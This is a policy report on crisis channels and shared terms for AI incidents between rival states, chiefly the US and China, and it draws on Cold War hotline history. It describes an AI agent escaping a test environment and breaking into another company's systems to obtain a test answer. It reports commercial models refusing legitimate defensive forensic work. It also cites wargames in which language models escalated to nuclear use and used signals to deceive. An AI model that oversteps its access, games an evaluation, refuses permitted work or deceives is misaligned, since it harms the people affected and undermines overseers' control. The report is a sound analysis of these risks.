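# Communication Channels and Shared Terms for Managing AI Risk Between Rival States

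## Why rival states need to talk about AI failures

Communication channels for AI risk are standing arrangements for two governments to contact each other when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails or someone misuses it. A channel may be a telephone line or just a list of named officials on each side. The idea comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders in 1963, after ordinary diplomatic messages had proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposed a similar link between Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

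An AI incident is a discrete event that causes or threatens serious harm, in which an AI system malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, or someone misuses or compromises it. A model that slowly gets worse at its job is a problem for its owner and gives no one a reason to contact a foreign official urgently.

### A port in a bad week

Suppose tensions are high between two rival states, Country A and Country B. A's navy is exercising close to B's coast, and each government has summoned the other's ambassador. One night, the computer network at B's largest container port begins to fail. Cranes stop, cargo records vanish, and staff who log back in are locked out again within seconds. The traffic causing the failure comes from rented servers in A. An AI agent, a program that works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps on a computer, is sending it. The agent escaped while a company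 in A was testing it. Nobody in A's government launched it, and nobody there has heard of it yet.

B's leaders need to know what happened, whether anyone intended it, and whether the agent will move on to the power grid. The port's logs record part of what happened, but only people in A can help with the other two questions, and B has good reason to doubt what they say. If B mistakes a test gone wrong for the start of a blockade, it may well retaliate.

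The civilian half of this story has a real counterpart. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems and taken many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model had powered the agent. Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they had escaped from a test environment while trying to solve an internal evaluation, for which OpenAI had deliberately lowered their safeguards. The two firms then investigated together, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help. Five days is a respectable time for companies on good terms, but it would be far too long for B's leaders with foreign warships offshore.

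### What AI adds to an ordinary accident

States have long dealt with cyber incidents, which, unlike a tanker running aground, are not visible to everyone. Much of what makes the port case hard would be familiar to anyone who has worked on such incidents.

Speed is the least new of the difficulties, since self-spreading programs have outrun human defenders for decades. But the software can now adjust its plan as it goes, so defenders need comparable software to follow it. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. A government could run into the same problem. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download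 and run.

The opacity of AI agents' behaviour is a bigger change. A conventional intrusion tool does what its author wrote it to do, so an investigator who takes it apart can often work out whether the author wanted money, secrets or damage. An agent's behaviour results from its training and its situation. OpenAI's models broke into another company to get the answer to a test. An outsider with only the logs would have seen an intruder collecting credentials and moving between internal systems, and might reasonably have concluded that this was espionage.

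That disrupts the usual method of attribution, which is finding out who caused an event and whether they intended it. In most cyber cases the two questions can be answered together, because a person with a motive is using the machine. In the port case, B could trace the traffic to the right company, and even the right server, without finding a motive. When the Morris worm of 1988 spread much further than the student who released it had planned, other programmers could read its code and see the mistake. Nobody can yet read a large model that way and say with confidence why it did what it did.

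Governments already depend on private firms for much of their cyber defence. When a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) fails, they need those firms even to understand what has failed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in China and the United States, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge while governments hold the power to manage a national crisis. B's call might reach A's foreign ministry in two minutes, but the ministry might then spend a day looking for the right engineer.

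Copying also makes it harder to tell who is running an agent and whether it has been shut off. Spies and criminals reuse one another's malware, so recognizing a tool has never proved who used it. AI models are much weaker evidence still, because their makers often publish them for anyone to use. An agent running on a Chinese model could belong to a gang in a third country, or to an American firm cleaning up after a break-in. And when A's company swears that it has switched off its agent, B still has to ask whether other copies exist.

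A wrong guess about who is behind an attack can lead a government to the wrong response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. The responses they favoured depended on whom they blamed, and those for China, for terrorists and for a rogue AI agent were incompatible with one another. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, about a week later in game time. Four two-hour sessions with an extreme scenario are thin evidence, and because the exercise put players only on the American side, it cannot show how Beijing would have read Washington's moves. The incompatibility is still believable, because a government could hardly retaliate against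 China while asking for its help with a runaway program.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

A conflict escalates when it becomes fiercer or wider in a way that at least one side takes seriously. Strategists distinguish three routes.

Deliberate escalation is a choice, as when Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle the British economy. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side crosses a line it did not mean to cross or did not know existed. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea on purpose, but Washington did not realize that the advance would bring China into the war. In accidental escalation, even the first act is unintended. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz.

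All of these kinds of escalation could happen in one night at the port. The agent's escape is an accident. Suppose B then disables the rented servers, which it considers a modest and proportionate reply, without knowing that A's navy also runs its supply system on them. B has escalated inadvertently. If A's admirals respond by disabling B's coastal radar, they escalate deliberately, though in their view B started it.

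The remedies differ too. Threats of punishment may deter a leader who is considering deliberate escalation, but they don't stop an agent acting without orders or help a commander who doesn't know which actions the rival would treat as escalation. That commander needs information about the rival's limits, while accidents call for careful handling beforehand and a quick, believable explanation afterwards. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, used Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to examine whether AI raises the risk between nuclear-armed rivals. A paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, lists three ways in which automated and autonomous systems drive escalation: a machine's error is hard to tell from a hostile act, fighting moves faster, and leaders act more boldly when fewer of their own people are at risk.

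Chris Meserole, a specialist in AI policy, holds that if a military AI accident looked like aggression, it would be extremely hard to calm the situation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this view and concludes that states should agree on how to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons. The order matters because a government that proposes a hotline during a crisis will look as if it is stalling.

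### Whom to call, and with what message

Xiao takes a list of frontier AI risks from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction, and systemic risks such as the effects on jobs and children. Systemic risks deserve talks, but they seldom need an urgent call. The list also omits military uses of AI. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers these under a separate group of risks to global security: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. For crisis communication, it is therefore useful to divide the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunction or loss of control, and military use between states.

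Misuse is the easiest to discuss, because the two governments are at least nominally on the same side. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, where Xiao is deputy director, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. Police forces, cyber security agencies and health authorities are the natural partners. They can tell their counterparts that a group is using a particular tool and ask them to look for it on their side. These exchanges go badly when one government suspects the other of sheltering the group.

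The port incident was a malfunction. Loss of control is a more serious form, in which people can no longer direct, oversee or stop an AI system, though American and Chinese experts define it differently. When an AI system malfunctions, the caller needs a civilian office that can quickly get the developer on the line. The most useful message a government can send is mildly embarrassing: the agent came from our country, we did not send it, and this is how to block it.

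When military AI fails, defence ministries and commanders need to be able to talk to each other. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wanting to tell its Chinese counterpart that the machine's behaviour is unintended. In a reported case from 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and US Central Command had not commented. If the account is right, an internal check prevented the boarding. A phone call might also have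 prevented it, but only if Washington had been willing to tell Beijing what it suspected, and perhaps how it was watching the ship. Military messages can reveal sensitive information, which is a good reason to expect fewer of them.

Proposals for US-China arrangements mostly follow these divisions. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes military and non-military subgroups, with different agencies in each. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, would place an incident channel in civilian agencies and handle clearly adversarial attacks by states elsewhere. But on Wednesday night B does not know which kind of event it has. B is calling to get the information it needs to classify the incident, so even a channel meant only for shared, blameless accidents has to accept the first call before anyone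 can say whether the event qualifies.

### What a channel needs in order to work

B is waiting for a notification, which is a factual message from one state to another that an event has happened or is about to happen, without an admission of fault. The US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 provided for one kind, advance warning of planned missile launches. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting", which suggests a duty owed to a regulator. A hotline is a channel dedicated to urgent messages between leaders or military commands, like the US-Soviet link of 1963.

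Notifications are a type of confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a state's actions easier for a rival to understand. For example, a state might tell a neighbour about a naval exercise before the ships leave harbour. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, includes sharing information about incidents among these measures. It also uses "inadvertent escalation" to describe leaders or operators making a situation worse by using AI inappropriately, which is not quite what strategists mean by the term. Since the term's meaning varies even among people writing in the same language, it is unlikely to be clearer in a translated message.

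Governments can work these issues out in official talks, known as Track I, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Experts and former officials can also hold unofficial talks, known as Track II. For example, a retired admiral and a computer scientist from each side might spend a weekend arguing over a draft list of incidents, and they can propose ideas that no serving diplomat could.

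This report will use cases from the Cold War onward to test any such arrangement against three needs. The most obvious is a way to reach the other side. Xiao proposes starting small, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and developing them into something more formal over time. For AI, the person who answers must also understand the message or be able to find someone who does within the hour.

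Both sides also need a shared understanding of key terms. After the two presidents met in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* observed that "AI" had no specific meaning in many US-China discussions and could refer to anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse. At the port, one side may describe a log file as showing an attack by the other's system, while the other side describes the same file as showing a malfunction.

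Finally, the states need to agree on who calls, how soon, with which facts, and who may authorise a reply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. The procedure also depends on shared terms. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which reports an attempt to design rules for escalating incidents to international level, found that even careful rules fail when the necessary definitions or data are missing. A and B could sign a promise to notify each other of any serious AI incident within an hour, but A's duty officer would have nothing to send on Wednesday night if the company had not told A's government that the agent was loose.

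## What national AI strategies can and cannot do alone

Governments write AI strategies for their own officials, companies and voters, but rivals read them too. A Chinese naval officer trying to predict how an American drone will behave near a Chinese ship has little to rely on besides these strategies and intelligence reports, and an American officer has even less information about Chinese drones. Both countries have written rules that should make AI accidents rarer, but people disagree about how much those rules can achieve while each government writes them alone.

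### What Washington has published

The oldest of the American documents is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy since 2012 on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once activated. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from an operator. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks.

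A rival can learn from the directive that American weapons are supposed to have limits in time and space, but not what those limits are for any given weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber tools, so it would not apply to an AI agent loose in a foreign port's network, even if the Pentagon had launched it.

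These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. A foreign planner who had studied the American limits in May could not be sure by autumn that they still applied.

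The January strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, is mostly about speed. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, wants troops to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so in principle the board could waive parts of it too. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a system does what its makers intend. One of his projects would build AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another is meant to turn deterrence into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", though the public text does not specify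 who would interpret them.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The headquarters should begin operating by 1 October 2027, but Congress still has to authorise it.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the same week as NSPM-11, addresses the most capable general-purpose models. It sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. It also orders a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

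Neither the order nor NSPM-11 provides for sharing any information with a rival state. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. Its only instruction on diplomacy is for the State Department to share American intelligence on threatening foreign AI with allies and partners. The classified annex may contain more, but it cannot reassure the Chinese government, which is not allowed to read it.

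### What Beijing has published

China's best-known document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards released in September 2025. The state newspaper China Daily described it in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The framework includes warnings that terrorists could use AI to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and end up "vying with humanity for control". American readers can learn from this that loss of control is an accepted concern among Chinese officials. But the standards committee has no authority over the People's Liberation Army, and the framework is addressed to developers and users of civilian AI.

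China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials must prepare for. Foreign governments can infer that senior officials in Beijing would learn of a serious accident quickly. However, the plan organises a response inside China and gives foreign officials no number to call.

On military AI, China's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats Chinese diplomats' long-standing argument at the United Nations that major powers should develop the technology prudently and keep weapons under human control. Qi Haotian, writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, describes China's efforts at restraint as more explicitly regulatory than America's. This fairly describes the rules China wants other states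 to accept, but for its own weapons China has published nothing like Directive 3000.09, which names officials, sets test requirements and lists exemptions. Meanwhile, the army is pursuing what Chinese leaders call "intelligentization" as part of a plan to complete its basic modernisation by 2035.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many reassuring speeches, including one in which China's ambassador to the UN called for humanity to keep the ability to press a stop button. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose the quotations to show that China might agree to some. The speeches are decent evidence that Chinese officials want to be heard expressing concern about AI, but an American admiral could not learn from them how the Chinese navy tests its drones.

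### Restraint that nobody can check

The argument against relying on national strategies has four premises of unequal strength: rivals cannot verify a state's declared restraint, the danger lies in how the two sides' systems interact, domestic incident reports do not reach other states, and safety measures can look hostile from abroad.

Verification is difficult because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and an update could remove that step overnight. Even Americans have trouble getting such information about their own country's weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how a reporter asked for months how the Pentagon was carrying out the reviews required by Directive 3000.09 and learned little about any particular weapon.

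An open society reveals a good deal about its direction. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began with $225 million and that a later budget request sought roughly $54 billion for it. Observers in Beijing could also follow the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. Both examples show acceleration, though. Restraint is harder for a rival to see, because a decision not to build a weapon leaves little trace.

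A promise made over a hotline is no easier to verify than one in a white paper. Talking has an advantage only when the message contains something the other side can test. If A tells B which addresses to block, B can block them and see within minutes whether the attack on its port stops. A strategy document published before the attack could not have listed those addresses.

### When two systems meet

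In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to set their prices for the same book about fruit flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the price passed 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in. Either program would have looked sensible in a test against a competitor whose price did not change.

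Military systems could get into the same kind of loop, with each side's software treating the other's reaction as a new provocation. Qi, in Xiao and colleagues, thinks the risk grows as AI moves from single weapons to the management of whole theatres of war, where commanders could lose control of a fast exchange. The Pentagon has anticipated this, and its directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries". But American and Chinese testers have to guess how the other side's software behaves, and neither government will hand over its code. The most they could plausibly share is rules of behaviour, such as how close a drone may come to a foreign ship.

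Nobody has observed a real confrontation between two great powers' autonomous forces, so much of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players commanded partly autonomous forces in an East Asian crisis. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. This was a single exploratory game, so it is evidence that such escalation can happen, but not of how often it does.

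Language models made it possible to run far more war games by replacing most of the people involved. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as governments of imaginary countries. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from friendly visits to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation. Arms races developed even from a peaceful start, and in rare cases a country launched nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and harmless, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one nuclear attack.

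*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with those of language models given the same options. They agreed on a fair amount, but the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the members hardly ever disagreed, which is a drawback if the models are used as advisers.

Work in 2025 suggested that these tendencies vary between models and that users can change them. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation markedly more often than others. Two ministries facing the same crisis could therefore get different advice because they use different models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025)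 reused the eight-country game and found that simple, non-technical interventions by the user greatly reduced escalation. An army could adopt such interventions immediately, without consulting other countries.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another as leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give way, and threats led to retaliation more often than compliance. The models could signal their intentions before acting, and they sometimes used these signals to deceive.

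The 95 per cent figure is a poor forecast of what real leaders would do, since they have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. The designers chose the scenarios and the available actions, and the models had nothing at stake. The studies are more useful for judging what might happen if officials took advice from such software under pressure, which Hegseth's plans for AI agents in battle management make a practical concern. They also provide weaker evidence for the value of communication than its supporters might hope, because the simulated leaders in Payne's study could talk to each other and used that channel to lie.

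### Reports that stop at the border

Under the formal rules, reporting does stay within each country. American developers who join the voluntary scheme deal with American agencies, and Chinese officials report to their own superiors. Information crosses borders more easily. Anyone in Beijing could read Hugging Face's account of its break-in the day the company published it. But the company chose to publish, and a navy whose drone had acted unexpectedly probably would not.

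American secrecy rules could widen the gap. The White House made access to unreleased models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and a classified process will set the threshold at which a model counts as especially capable. An official who learned through this scheme that a model had escaped might have good reason to warn China but no clear authority to do so.

Domestic reporting still has to come first, as the port case showed. The missing piece is a fairly small one, a rule written in advance about who may pass which facts to a foreign government. A state could write its half of that rule alone, but it would also need to know who in the other government would receive those facts.

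### Safety that looks like preparation

The American clearinghouse is meant to get software flaws fixed, but it will also give the government an early list of unfixed flaws. The National Security Agency, which is helping to form it, also hacks foreign networks, so Chinese analysts have good reason to suspect that the list could be used for hacking. Americans drew the same inference about China when it began in 2021 to require companies to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested the following year that the rule might be helping Chinese state hackers.

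Rivals can interpret ordinary military purchases this way too. Qi observes that each side tends to feel pressured by the other's new deployments and then spends more to catch up. He thinks the result is worse than the usual security dilemma, in which two frightened states arm only to protect themselves, because both governments also hope that AI will shift the balance in their favour. Export controls on chips, which Washington defends on security grounds and Beijing regards as containment, make it harder for either side to trust what the other says about safety.

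Officials can be suspicious even of an offer of help. Senator Gallego's office published a list of questions for Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents so that the United States would lose access to foreign bases. The question was reasonable, but an official who has been considering that possibility may well take a Chinese call about a malfunctioning American drone as the start of a propaganda campaign.

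Measures that make a state safer alarm its rivals only when they also make it stronger, as better cyber defence does. A time limit on a weapon's attack, or a switch that turns the weapon off, threatens nobody.

### The case for acting alone

A state can prevent many accidents on its own, which leaves fewer to explain to its rivals. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. It did so without waiting for a treaty, and American officials described the idea in public partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. The fail-safes in Directive 3000.09 are also unilateral safeguards, as is the internal check that reportedly stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

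Published doctrine also helps, even when rivals can't verify it. Horowitz said that one aim of revising the directive in 2023 was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of it. A Chinese commander who knows that American weapons are meant to stop attacking outside a set area has a reason to wonder whether a drone that continues its attack beyond that area has malfunctioned.

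All this depends on governments doing the work. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. As of February 2026, the Pentagon's independent testing office had just 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes on its oversight list. The programmes cover all kinds of weapons, and the armed services, which run their own tests, may have tested the other 95 or so. Still, with so few programmes on the list, it is hard to argue that rigorous independent testing makes talks with a rival unnecessary.

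Some people go further and hold that superiority is the safer course. In NSPM-11, the White House promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Supporters argue that a rival that expects to lose is less likely to start a fight, that a country well ahead has room to be careful, and that a country that holds back leaves its enemies to learn faster. On the last point, CSIS writes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Its main evidence is that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, although it concedes that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single machine. Its recommendation is more modest than that sentence suggests. It wants the United States to experiment on its own training ranges and systematically evaluate where the systems fail.

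The White House promises an "enduring" lead, but in his own memorandum Hegseth treats models a few months old as out of date and expects the race to continue for the foreseeable future, which makes a lasting lead seem unlikely. A large lead also has dangers. Qi warns that if AI helped one side find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the weaker side might feel it had to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. The Cuban missile crisis offers evidence both for and against seeking superiority. American nuclear superiority may well have helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to withdraw his missiles, but Soviet inferiority was one of his reasons for sending them.

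Superiority does little about accidents. A rival's stronger navy does not help B's engineers find out who sent the agent into their port, and it gives B's leaders more to fear while they wait. A government can also stay in contact with a rival while keeping its lead. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when the two countries signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

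## When hotlines were answered and when they were not

The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 linked teletype machines, which print typed messages sent over a wire. There was never a red telephone on the president's desk. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes how four American machines went to the Kremlin and four East German ones went to Washington. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

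### Why the first hotline used text

Each side typed in its own language and the receiving side translated. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments rejected voice because leaders would have had to rely on hurried interpreting, while text gave them time to read before they replied. A typed message also arrives even if the leader at the other end does not want to talk, an advantage that became clearer when later hotlines used voice.

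According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the agreement required each government to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The American terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, where operators and translators worked in shifts. Their first message, on 30 August 1963, was the typing-test sentence about a quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Operators tested the link every day after that, which showed that the machines worked and that someone was awake at the terminal. As test messages over the years, the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov.

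The link's best-known use came during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two sides exchanged almost two dozen messages. On 8 June, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. The US Navy sent planes from a carrier towards the scene. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and, without an explanation from Washington, could easily have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate, and asked him to tell the others concerned. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

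Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day. It is hard to know how much the hotline contributed, but it let each leader quickly learn what the other wanted him to believe. Richard Nixon used it during the wars of 1971 and 1973. No government has published a full list of its uses, so its reputation is based on a few famous cases.

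Engineers later added satellite circuits and fax machines. Since 2008 the link has carried messages over a secure computer connection, and it still has no voice line.

### Notices that no leader has to read

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Washington wanted in 1963 to keep the link mainly for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. That left no suitable channel for routine notices, such as the date of a missile test, which the other side's radar operators need but which don't require a president's personal attention.

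In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which began work the following year. The American centre belongs to the State Department and has staff on duty around the clock. Elmgren and Koh note that a diplomat directs it, with a senior military officer as deputy. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, stating the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. A duty officer enters these details in a fixed format, and the officer at the other end can read them without interpreting tone and reply without asking a minister for permission.

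The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications through the centres under New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the notices the treaty required, but it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Even during the war in Ukraine, neither side wanted the other to mistake a test for an attack.

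In 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. If an attack on one country's networks seemed to come from the other, officials could use the centres to ask about it quickly. The two presidents also set up a voice line between the White House's cyber coordinator and a senior official on Russia's Security Council, and exchanges between the countries' computer emergency teams.

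On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, Washington used the centres to tell Moscow that it had detected malicious Russian activity against American election systems. It warned that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and, after the election, denied the accusation through the same channel.

The channel had worked technically, but its designers had built it for factual notices and questions, and Washington used it for an accusation that Moscow had every reason to deny. A notice about an escaped AI agent, like the one B was waiting for at the port, would suit the channel better. But a government secretly behind the attack could send an identical notice.

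### Washington calls Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American intelligence had wrongly marked the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that President Jiang Zemin would not take Bill Clinton's call for several days and that China suspended military contacts. Belgrade may be the closest case in this history to an AI targeting accident, because precise weapons hit the wrong place as a result of bad data, and many people in China have never believed that it was a mistake.

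In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, writes that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The American Foreign Policy Council says it took 12 hours for the US ambassador to get a meeting with Chinese diplomats. The sources also disagree about whether anyone used the presidential hotline. Elmgren and Koh list the collision among unanswered hotline calls, while Pacific Forum reports that nobody used the hotline. In either case, the US government heard nothing from China about the crew during the first night.

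The two defence ministries agreed on their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. The procedure they adopted asks for 48 hours' notice of ordinary calls but lets either side request a call without notice in a crisis. If the official requested is unavailable, the other side may offer someone else. The Department of Defense published the procedure as *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). Critics often complain that the line requires 48 hours' notice, which would make it useless for an AI system moving at machine speed. Elmgren and Koh repeat this complaint, which leaves out the exception for crises.

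The rest of the procedure is also slow. The side receiving a request has 24 hours to reply in writing, and it may refuse. The two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the first proposal. The arrangement is voluntary, so a minister can decline a call from the other side during a crisis without breaking the rules.

The line has had a poor record in confrontations. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, in an Associated Press report. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In December 2016, a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater drone. The Chinese crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages asking for it back, then ignored them. Nobody appears to have used the line, and China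 returned the drone five days later.

A call in the autumn of 2020 went better. Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to Track II, because unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon what was worrying Beijing before Milley called.

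In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as its territory. Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China then cancelled several sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and suspended cooperation on law enforcement and climate change. It never formally suspended the telephone link, but few American officials could have expected an answer.

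On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to call Wei Fenghe, his Chinese counterpart, who declined to take the call, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Beijing maintained that the balloon was a civilian craft blown off course. If so, China could have notified Washington of the mishap a week earlier, when the balloon was still approaching American airspace.

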